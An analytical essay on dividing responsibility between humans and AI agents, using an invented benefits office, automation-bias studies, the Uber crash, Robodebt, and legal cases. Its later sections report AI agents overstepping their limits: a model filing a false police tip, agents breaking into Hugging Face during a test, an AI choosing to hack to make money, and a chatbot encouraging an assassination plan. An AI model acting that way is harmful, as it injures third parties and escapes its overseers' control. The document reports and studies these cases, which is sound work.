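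In the benefits office, the length of an epoch determines whether there is a loop. If an epoch is the time taken to decide one claim, the agent learns from the decision only after the epoch ends, so the office counts as a one-way chain. If an epoch is a year, there is a loop, but the model treats the caseworker's standards as fixed for that year, even though the drift is largely a change in those standards.

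Drift would also make the agent seem less autonomous. As the caseworker grows stricter, they would approve more of the agent's refusals, and the agent's beliefs would become more like theirs. The office in the original example is therefore probably well below the threshold, and it may move further below as wrongful refusals increase. The theorem does not explain why responsibility is hard to assign there.

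### Measuring autonomy in a real office

Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating executive autonomy from records of what people approved and rejected. If the caseworker approved everything without reading it, the agent would appear to have almost no autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes first running an agent on a task without help, then recording how much user involvement it needs to succeed. That involvement is easier to observe, but it is a different measure from executive autonomy, so it cannot simply be put into the formula.

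Epistemic autonomy is harder to measure, because it depends on how much information the agent's beliefs share with the supervisor's. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that any guaranteed lower bound on shared information can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. This limit hardly matters for yes-or-no predictions, but if an agent had thousands of related beliefs, an auditor might need an impossible number of cases to prove that those beliefs depended heavily on the caseworker's.

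Small errors could also change the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate that if both kinds of autonomy are off by some amount, Λ can be off by up to twice that amount. The trading firm in their example is only 0.046 below the threshold, so errors of 0.023 would be enough to make it unclear which side it is on.

The proof treats the threshold as free of measurement error because it depends only on who influences whom. But Srinivasan (2026) notes that interactions between AI agents are typically unlogged and difficult to reconstruct. Habits that staff pick up from each other are no easier to map. An investigator who missed a loop of two participants and believed the smallest loop had three would calculate a threshold of 0.67 when the true threshold is 0.5.

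### Whether the shares must add up to one

Completeness makes more sense for compensation than for blame. A claimant who lost £3,000 should get £3,000 back, so if one party pays less, another must pay more. But if two caseworkers agree to refuse a claim they know is valid, neither is only half as guilty as a caseworker who refused it alone.

Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker axiom under which an institution assigns only a fraction γ of the responsibility. The threshold becomes 1 − γ/|C_min|, so an institution that assigns 80 per cent could accept a Λ of 0.6 in a loop of two. They regard any unassigned responsibility as a failure of governance. But some harms are nobody's fault, and assigning all the blame for them would mean blaming someone unfairly.

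They also cite joint and several liability in support of completeness, although it works differently. Under this rule, according to FindLaw, a claimant who wins against several defendants can collect the full damages from any one of them. Under non-joint liability, each losing defendant owes only their own share. Wright's *Allocating Liability Among Multiple Responsible Causes* (1988) defends the joint rule. The rule can get the claimant paid in full even if one defendant is bankrupt, and before anyone has agreed on shares. However, the claimant still has to win against at least one defendant, which may be impossible if the law requires fault and nobody was at fault.

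The theorem also leaves open whether a group can be held responsible for outcomes that can't be attributed to its members individually. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest giving responsibility to coalitions, with functions that can assign a group more than the sum of its members' shares. In the benefits office, such a function could assign the loop's 2.57 points to the caseworker and the agent together, and none to either alone. They also mention the Shapley value, but it would divide the total into individual shares again, which could exceed what each participant could foresee. They leave the details to later work.

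Beckers and Teubner, in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations*, see a need to treat people and algorithms as a collective actor when their actions are too closely intertwined to separate. Someone would still have to pay and explain for the collective, because a caseworker and software have no shared funds or spokesperson. The office could accept that duty before using the agent, without measuring anyone's autonomy.

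## What a human approval is worth

Many organisations try to settle who is responsible for an AI agent's output by having a person approve it. In the invented benefits office, a refusal takes effect only when the caseworker signs it, so every refusal has a caseworker's name on record. The signature shows that the caseworker had the authority to decide. Blame also requires knowledge and control, which means the caseworker must be able to tell whether the recommendation is right and to reject it without an unreasonable burden.

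### Authority without understanding

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) consider what happens when agents produce decisions faster than people can check them. They write about software development, where a person approves each change an agent proposes, but they intend the argument to apply to any decision that is hard or impossible to undo. They define a person as having authority over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one who makes it, and capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong well enough to take responsibility for it. There is a "responsibility vacuum" when a decision takes effect and nobody has both.

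A reviewer can understand everything they sign if they receive no more decisions each day than one person can properly check. If they receive far more, they keep approving them but rely on quick signals, such as a green tick from an automated test. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. An auditor can't find it in the records, because the signature looks the same whether or not the reviewer properly checked the decision.

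Suppose the caseworker has 420 minutes a day to review claims and needs 20 minutes to check one properly against the payslips and the earnings database. *H* is then 21 claims a day.

| Claims a day (*G*) | Minutes available for each | Share the caseworker could check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | All |
| 30 | 14 | 70% |
| 60 | 7 | 35% |
| 210 | 2 | 10% |

Romanchuk and Bondar believe that at some point above *H*, review stops working as a check instead of getting gradually worse. If the caseworker needs at least 14 minutes to follow a claim, even when hurrying, that point is 30 claims a day. But this assumes that the caseworker spends the same time on every claim. With 60 claims, seven minutes on each may be useless, but the caseworker could instead spend 20 minutes on each of 21 claims and sign the other 39 unread. About a third of the decisions would then get a real review, though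 few offices would want to admit that the rest got none.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated checks makes matters worse, because each check gives reviewers another quick signal but no more time, so they look at fewer of the original documents. This is plausible, but a reliable check can also save work. If an automatic comparison with the earnings database replaced eight minutes of the caseworker's time, *H* would rise to 35. Romanchuk and Bondar would reply that the office could then send the caseworker more claims until *G* exceeded *H* again.

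The paper argues from assumptions and reports no measurements, and its case study is schematic code. It says the argument does not require an estimate of the threshold. That is reasonable for the claim that some rate is too fast for any reviewer, but the argument does not show that any particular organisation has reached that rate.

A person can have authority over a whole batch of decisions, although one of the assumptions is that authority attaches only to single decisions, so that nobody is responsible for the batch. Somebody in the office decided to send one caseworker 210 claims a day. That person had authority over the workload and could have understood the problem by dividing the 420 minutes in the working day by 210, which leaves two minutes per claim. The effect of this workload is easy to foresee, unlike the size of the drift. Even if nobody was in a position to understand a particular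 refusal, responsibility for leaving it unchecked can be traced to whoever set the workload.

Unread approvals also do harm in a loop because the agent learns from them as if they were human judgements. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent wrongly recommend refusal for one more in every hundred people entitled to the money. If the caseworker and the agent respond to each other as strongly as before, the update eventually raises wrongful refusals by 2.9 percentage points. If the caseworker instead reviews only 35 per cent of claims and signs the rest unread, the caseworker passes on 93 per cent of the agent's errors rather than 80 per cent. The loop gain rises from 0.72 to 0.84, and the same update eventually raises wrongful refusals by 5.7 points instead of 2.9.

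### Measuring the reviewer's share

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) test a way to measure how much a person contributes to decisions they make with an automated aid. The person's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about their decision that remains once the aid's recommendation is known. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome.

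Suppose the agent in the invented office recommends refusing half of all claims. If the caseworker always follows it, the observer has no uncertainty left and the caseworker's share is zero. If the caseworker's decisions are unrelated to the recommendations, the share is 100 per cent. If the caseworker departs from one recommendation in ten, overturning refusals as often as approvals, the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits out of one, so the share is 47 per cent. Departing from one in fifty gives a share of 14 per cent.

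In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw rectangles one at a time and judged each as sound or defective from its length, while a red or green light showed the aid's classification. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, and the researchers made them overlap more for half of the students. Every student worked with a weak aid, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 per cent. Douer and Meyer compared each group's actual share with the share of someone who combined both sources of information perfectly.

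| Student's own ability | Aid | Ideal share (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69 | 77 |
| Weak | Strong | 12 | 46 |
| Strong | Weak | 87 | 85 |
| Strong | Strong | 47 | 60 |

The weak students with the strong aid took on nearly four times as much responsibility as their ability warranted. They would have done better by copying the aid every time. In a second experiment, 30 more students in the same position took on 43 per cent of the responsibility. Students' ratings of their own contribution matched their actual shares quite well, so they seem to have known how much they were relying on themselves. They took on too much because they overestimated how good they were at the task.

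Even a weak reviewer should sometimes contribute a lot. The second experiment also used an aid that distinguished the items just as well but showed a red light 80 per cent of the time, as if its designers were much more worried about missing a defect. The ideal human share with this aid was 73 per cent, and the students took on 85 per cent. An agent whose supplier had set it to put avoiding overpayments above almost everything else would also need a caseworker who did more of the work.

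The share measures how much influence a caseworker has, not how carefully they review claims, so a small share does not excuse them. A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on every claim and finds the agent right each time has a share of zero, the same as one who signs everything unread. A caseworker who overturns one recommendation in ten at random has a share of 47 per cent.

The measure also works badly in a loop. When an agent has learned from the caseworker, the agreement between them partly reflects the caseworker's own earlier decisions, but the measure attributes all of it to the agent. Douer and Meyer warn in their later paper that the calculation may not apply when people's behaviour changes over time, as the caseworker's does here.

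### What people do with wrong advice

The evidence closest to the invented office comes from a randomised experiment reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. The control group worked alone and got 49 per cent right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at between 53 and 100 per cent. This group averaged 70 per cent.

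Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate, though. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38 per cent without a suggestion and 18.5 per cent with a wrong one. On the easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds.

The caseworkers could barely tell how accurate the chatbot was. The correlation between their estimates of its accuracy and its actual accuracy was 0.04, and they agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. They therefore also rejected a lot of good advice, and got only 76 per cent of the answers right with chatbots that were at least 96 per cent accurate.

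Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with error-free suggestions. Every doctor had access to the AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

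Showing reviewers the evidence behind a recommendation can backfire too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then see an AI system's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where a source did.

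These are small numbers, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But the result suggests that a feedback loop could make an agent's recommendation look better supported than it is. If the agent attached three similar past refusals, they would look like good evidence, even though the caseworker had made them by following the same agent's earlier recommendations.

Experience helps people somewhat in resisting an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784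 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when each correction took extra work. The caseworker who has to justify every disagreement in writing faces the same kind of extra work.

People do not always defer to AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they made this mistake. The 9 per cent seems to be a share of all trials, including those with correct advice, so it cannot be compared directly with the doctors' figures.

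How an organisation presents an AI can also affect how often people follow its wrong advice. The Indian community health workers in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) followed 58.7 per cent of wrong advice even in clear-cut cases, but only 9.1 per cent when it came from a version called Health-Dept-Bot. They still followed 90.5 per cent of that version's correct advice.

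### Review under a doubled workload

These experiments mostly gave people a fixed set of questions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were proposing 44.3 changes a month each, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, but cannot tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

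The number of changes more than tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of changes.

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. This looks a lot like Romanchuk and Bondar's prediction that approvals increase when *G* rises and *H* does not. However, a reviewer who approves a change silently may have read it closely and found nothing to say. He and colleagues also found that changes labelled as AI-written received slightly more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month.

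Data from other organisations show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure was 46 per cent for changes with no detectable AI use, so attention to human work fell too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the open-source changes people made with AI had no explicit review.

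Thinner human review did no obvious harm at the company. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. Perhaps the old reviews had caught few serious problems, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. But He and colleagues note that counting these reversals misses many defects and maintenance problems, and that they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Wrongful refusals in a benefits office would be even harder to detect by counting reversals, because the office reverses a refusal only if somebody appeals.

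A good record also doesn't make the reviewers better able to answer for what they approved. If one of the unread changes had caused a serious failure, the person who approved it would have had little to say about it, no matter how many of the others had worked.

### Screeners who overruled a faulty score

Human review can work well in real cases with real consequences. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores in some cases. The researchers later recalculated the scores it should have displayed and compared both sets with the workers' decisions.

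The workers' decisions followed the correct scores, which they had never seen, more closely than the scores on their screens. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the true score was higher than the one shown, compared with about 30 per cent otherwise. They seem to have been right to do so, because more than half of the investigated families whose risk the tool had underestimated later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

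Workers also overruled the tool when it flagged a case for mandatory investigation, although this required a supervisor's approval. They did so in 34 per cent of all flagged cases and in 43 per cent of those the tool should not have flagged. At lower scores, they were not clearly better at spotting overestimates.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the review worked, but they discussed it with the county's staff and suggested several reasons. The workers heard the call themselves and had the access and time to check the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed and had the authority to disagree with it. The tool also did not explain its scores. An explanation might have revealed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers not to look at the records, much as convincing sources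 persuaded the doctors.

The best sign of good review is that people disagree with the machine more often when it is wrong. The overall rate of disagreement is a much weaker sign, since a good reviewer of an excellent agent will rarely disagree. The call workers did disagree more often when the machine was wrong, though the difference was modest in the flagged cases. The Los Angeles caseworkers did much worse, because their agreement did not depend on how good the chatbot was.

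A caseworker in a loop could have every advantage the call workers had and still miss the drift. The call workers' tool had misread the records, but in the invented office the caseworker's own standards have shifted along with the agent's. Good review there also needs a standard from outside the loop, such as the results of appeals. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether, even without a loop, workers who start after a tool arrives will be as good at correcting it as those who started before.

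### When blaming the reviewer is unfair

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The caseworker in the invented office could easily become a moral crumple zone, because only their name is on the refusals.

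It is unfair to blame a reviewer who could not reasonably have recognised the mistake or acted on it, unless the reviewer was at fault for being in that position. A caseworker with two minutes per claim is usually in that position. So is one who has plenty of time but sees only the agent's summary of the file, or one whose manager punishes disagreement. The blame is still unfair if the caseworker formally agreed to be responsible for everything they sign, because that agreement may give them a duty to answer for the refusals but not the knowledge to prevent them.

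It is fair to blame a reviewer who had the time, the documents and the authority but did not look, or who missed a mistake that was obvious at a glance, such as a refusal for a missing payslip when the payslip is in the file. A caseworker who falsely signs that they have read a file can be blamed for the false statement, because it hides the problem from anyone who might fix it. A caseworker with 60 claims a day who reads only the 21 easiest has made a poor choice within limits that somebody else set.

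Douer and Meyer propose scoring how reasonable a person's action was in a single past decision. They compare its expected value with that of the best available action, given what the person knew at the time. The score is 1 if the person chose the best action and gets closer to 0 the worse the choice was. A caseworker who has two minutes to decide and knows that the agent is usually right would score 1 for following its recommendation to refuse, even if the refusal turned out to be wrong.

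That seems correct for someone who had no chance to learn more. But a caseworker who had an hour and didn't open the file would also score 1, because they knew just as little when they signed. An investigator therefore has to ask why the caseworker knew so little.

Often the caseworker is only partly to blame. As with the drift, the workload may excuse the individual refusals but not the caseworker's failure to report the problem. Suppose the caseworker realised in March that nobody could check 60 claims a day, but said nothing until a claimant appealed in September. The manager who set the workload is to blame for most of what went wrong, and the riskier it was to speak up, the less the caseworker is to blame for staying silent. If the caseworker had told the manager in March and the manager had changed nothing, it would be unfair to blame the caseworker at all.

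The caseworker would still owe the claimant an answer in each of these cases, even if the answer is only that they signed the refusal without having time to read the claim. That is a poor answer, but it is useful to the claimant because it lets them ask who decided that two minutes was enough.

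## Who gets blamed when automated decisions fail

Official reports on two failures show how institutions have assigned responsibility when people and machines shared a task. The first was a 2018 crash in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The second was Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits.

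Neither case involved an AI agent or a mixed loop. The car did not learn from the person in its driving seat, and Robodebt's formula stayed the same whatever officials did. But both cases raise questions that a claimant in the invented benefits office would also ask: who set up the system, who could see the harm, who could have stopped it, and who had to answer for it.

### The two systems

Uber fitted its own driving system to a Volvo and put an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over when necessary. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, states that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never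 classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it registered that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking could handle. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only soften a crash it couldn't prevent, and relied on the operator instead. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

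Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits, and the government launched it in mid-2015. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". This spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year, although their benefits depended on what they had earned each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported earning nothing.

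InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that Robodebt wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

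### Who could have stopped the harm

Vasquez had the last chance to prevent the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. But Uber had earlier chances. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Federal investigators quoted by Fortune (2019) said the aim was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". A later Fortune article (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That software came after several reviews of the crash, so it does not prove that Uber could easily have written it beforehand, but leaving the Volvo's safety systems on would have been much simpler.

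The NTSB describes Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The case resembles half of a mixed loop, since the car's behaviour affected the operator's attention but that attention did not affect how the car drove. Uber could have expected that some operators would look away, though it could hardly have predicted when.

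Robodebt's harm was visible for years. APRA notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it until November 2019. People who received notices could see that their own debts were wrong but could not stop the scheme. Staff who dealt with the public may have seen the pattern too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended giving these staff better ways to tell their managers what they were seeing.

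In its summary of findings, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists government lawyers, an appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman (who investigates complaints against the government) and the information commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme, but "did not or could not". Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, was in a better position to act. The Northern Daily Leader quotes the commission's finding that she "did nothing of substance" when she received information showing that income averaging was illegal.

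Uber kept a person in the car to catch the machine's mistakes, whereas Robodebt removed people from much of the process. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. Uber's Tempe crash suggests that putting one person back would not have been enough unless that person had a realistic chance of noticing mistakes.

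### Who answered for the failures

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, so these findings concern only causal responsibility. The labels "probable cause" and "contributing factor" also do not measure how much each party contributed. If the Volvo's emergency braking would have prevented the death, Uber's decision to switch it off was as much a but-for cause as Vasquez's inattention.

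Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

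Vasquez is an obvious but only partial example of the moral crumple zone, because an operator who had the time and ability to watch the road, and whose job was to do so, can fairly take some of the blame. It is harder to defend the operator being convicted of a crime when the company was not, since the people who switched off the emergency braking had far longer to think about their decision.

In the Robodebt case, most of the blame went to much more senior people. The Northern Daily Leader reported that those the commission criticised included at least seven public servants, and that Campbell's employer had suspended her without pay from a later senior post. Information Age says that 16 people were referred over the affair to the Australian Public Service Commission, which deals with misconduct by officials. The Royal Commission also recommended changing the law so that officials could face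 disciplinary findings after leaving their posts. This would help in cases like that of the retired manager in the benefits office.

A sealed part of the report referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, the commission announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). According to its summary, Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither of them to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

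Both findings are about misleading other officials, not the debts themselves. As Thompson observed of oil spills, it is often easier to attribute a specific act than the whole harm. The commission cleared the other four people of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice that the advice was misleading. But it was investigating corruption in a few specific events, so the four could still bear some responsibility for the scheme in other senses.

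SBS reports that in 2021 the Federal Court approved a state-funded settlement worth A$1.8 billion between the government and the scheme's victims. This was five years before the corruption findings, which suggests that victims can be compensated before everyone agrees on who was to blame.

### The agent incidents of 2026

More recent failures have involved AI agents, and the companies that built them have had to answer for what happened. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October, describes this and other incidents. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police had marked the tip as spam. They called the two-month delay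 in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police were complaining about answerability, and their complaint would stand even if nobody at Anthropic deserved blame for the tip itself.

Also in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", acknowledging the danger without saying who was at fault. But California argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If the court agrees, OpenAI will have been at fault before the agents did anything, much as the technician in the benefits office might be at fault for connecting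 the loop without precautions.

These cases show that a company can face demands for an explanation, and even a lawsuit, when no operator like Vasquez is the obvious person to blame. Unlike the benefits office case, though, they did not involve long-running mixed loops.

### What the law says about blaming the machine

A company that uses an AI system might argue that the system, not the company, made the mistake. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's real policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow applications after travel. When Moffatt claimed the difference, Air Canada denied that it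 was liable for what the chatbot had told him.

The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is better evidence of how a judge is likely to react to this argument than of settled law.

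California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, rules out a similar defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot answer a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was at fault. If a court applied the same rule to the benefits office, neither the office nor the supplier could escape liability by blaming the agent, but each could still blame the other. The rule would not help to divide responsibility for the 3.57 points of extra refusals, and a claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case.

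Foreseeability may therefore matter a lot in California's case against OpenAI. Even if AB 316 applies, the state will probably have to do more than show that the company's agents were involved.

Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who gives an agent a lawful goal. The agent decides to commit a crime to achieve it, and hires people through an online platform to carry out the physical tasks. The user did not intend a crime, the people hired may not know they are taking part in one, and the law does not treat the agent as having a mind, so perhaps none of them would be guilty.

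In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook thinks a person who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement if it is intentional. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on the company behind it. Chail could be held responsible for his own actions, but nobody was criminally responsible for encouraging him.

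Krook would close the gap partly with strict liability, which does not require intent. It would apply to users and hired workers for commonly known risks, and to developers for some public harms. This might make people more careful. But strict liability is easier to justify for compensation than for a criminal conviction, because a conviction normally implies that the person deserved blame.

### How people judge humans and AI

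Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so it matters how ordinary people make such judgements. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of this question with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the loss and how much blame each deserved.

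In the first study, a user asked an AI to make money, and the AI chose to do so by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. In the second study, the user explicitly ordered the hacking and received more blame than the AI, 87 to 47. In a third version, the AI chose both the goal and the method, after deciding that money would increase its influence. The user's blame rating was 49, close to the 45 when the user had asked for money.

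The third study swapped the roles, so that an AI gave instructions and a person carried them out. This allows a comparison between humans and AI systems that did the same thing:

| What the party did | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked because of that order | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
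| Chose to hack, and did it | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

People got higher ratings than AI systems in every role. Some of the difference in blame is justified, because a person can understand that a crime is wrong and refuse to take part. But this does not explain why participants thought a person had done more to *cause* the loss. Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution. For the same role, the average answers for humans and AI systems differed by at most about 7 points, while the causal ratings differed by 13 to 26. So participants seem to have thought the two made roughly the same difference to the outcome, but still called the human more of a cause. The comparison is between separate groups of participants, all judging fictional cases.

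In one study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. The company had either ignored the results of a safety test or never run one, and participants rated it as highly causal in both versions. Adding the company lowered the ratings for the user but left those for the AI largely unchanged.

In another study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28 and their causal rating from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. Shapley shares also fall when an investigator counts more parties, but that is because they divide a fixed total. These participants could have given everyone 100. If the effect carries over to real disputes, a lawyer could make the benefits office look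 less responsible by describing the agent, its memory and its database as three separate systems.

### When blame moves to the person in charge

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how 307 people living in the United States, Japan and Germany reacted to Sparrow's example. In it, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half of the conditions and an AI system that could make its own decisions in the other half. Each participant read only one version.

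Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Still, the AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany. These participants mostly did not resist the idea of a morally responsible machine, although Sparrow had expected people to do so.

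Participants rated the general as more responsible when the pilot was an AI, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. The average rating for the pilot and the general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. This fits the idea that people want to assign a certain amount of responsibility for the deaths and move some of it to the general when the pilot is an AI. But the experiment did not test that explanation directly, and a non-significant difference does not show that the combined ratings were equal.

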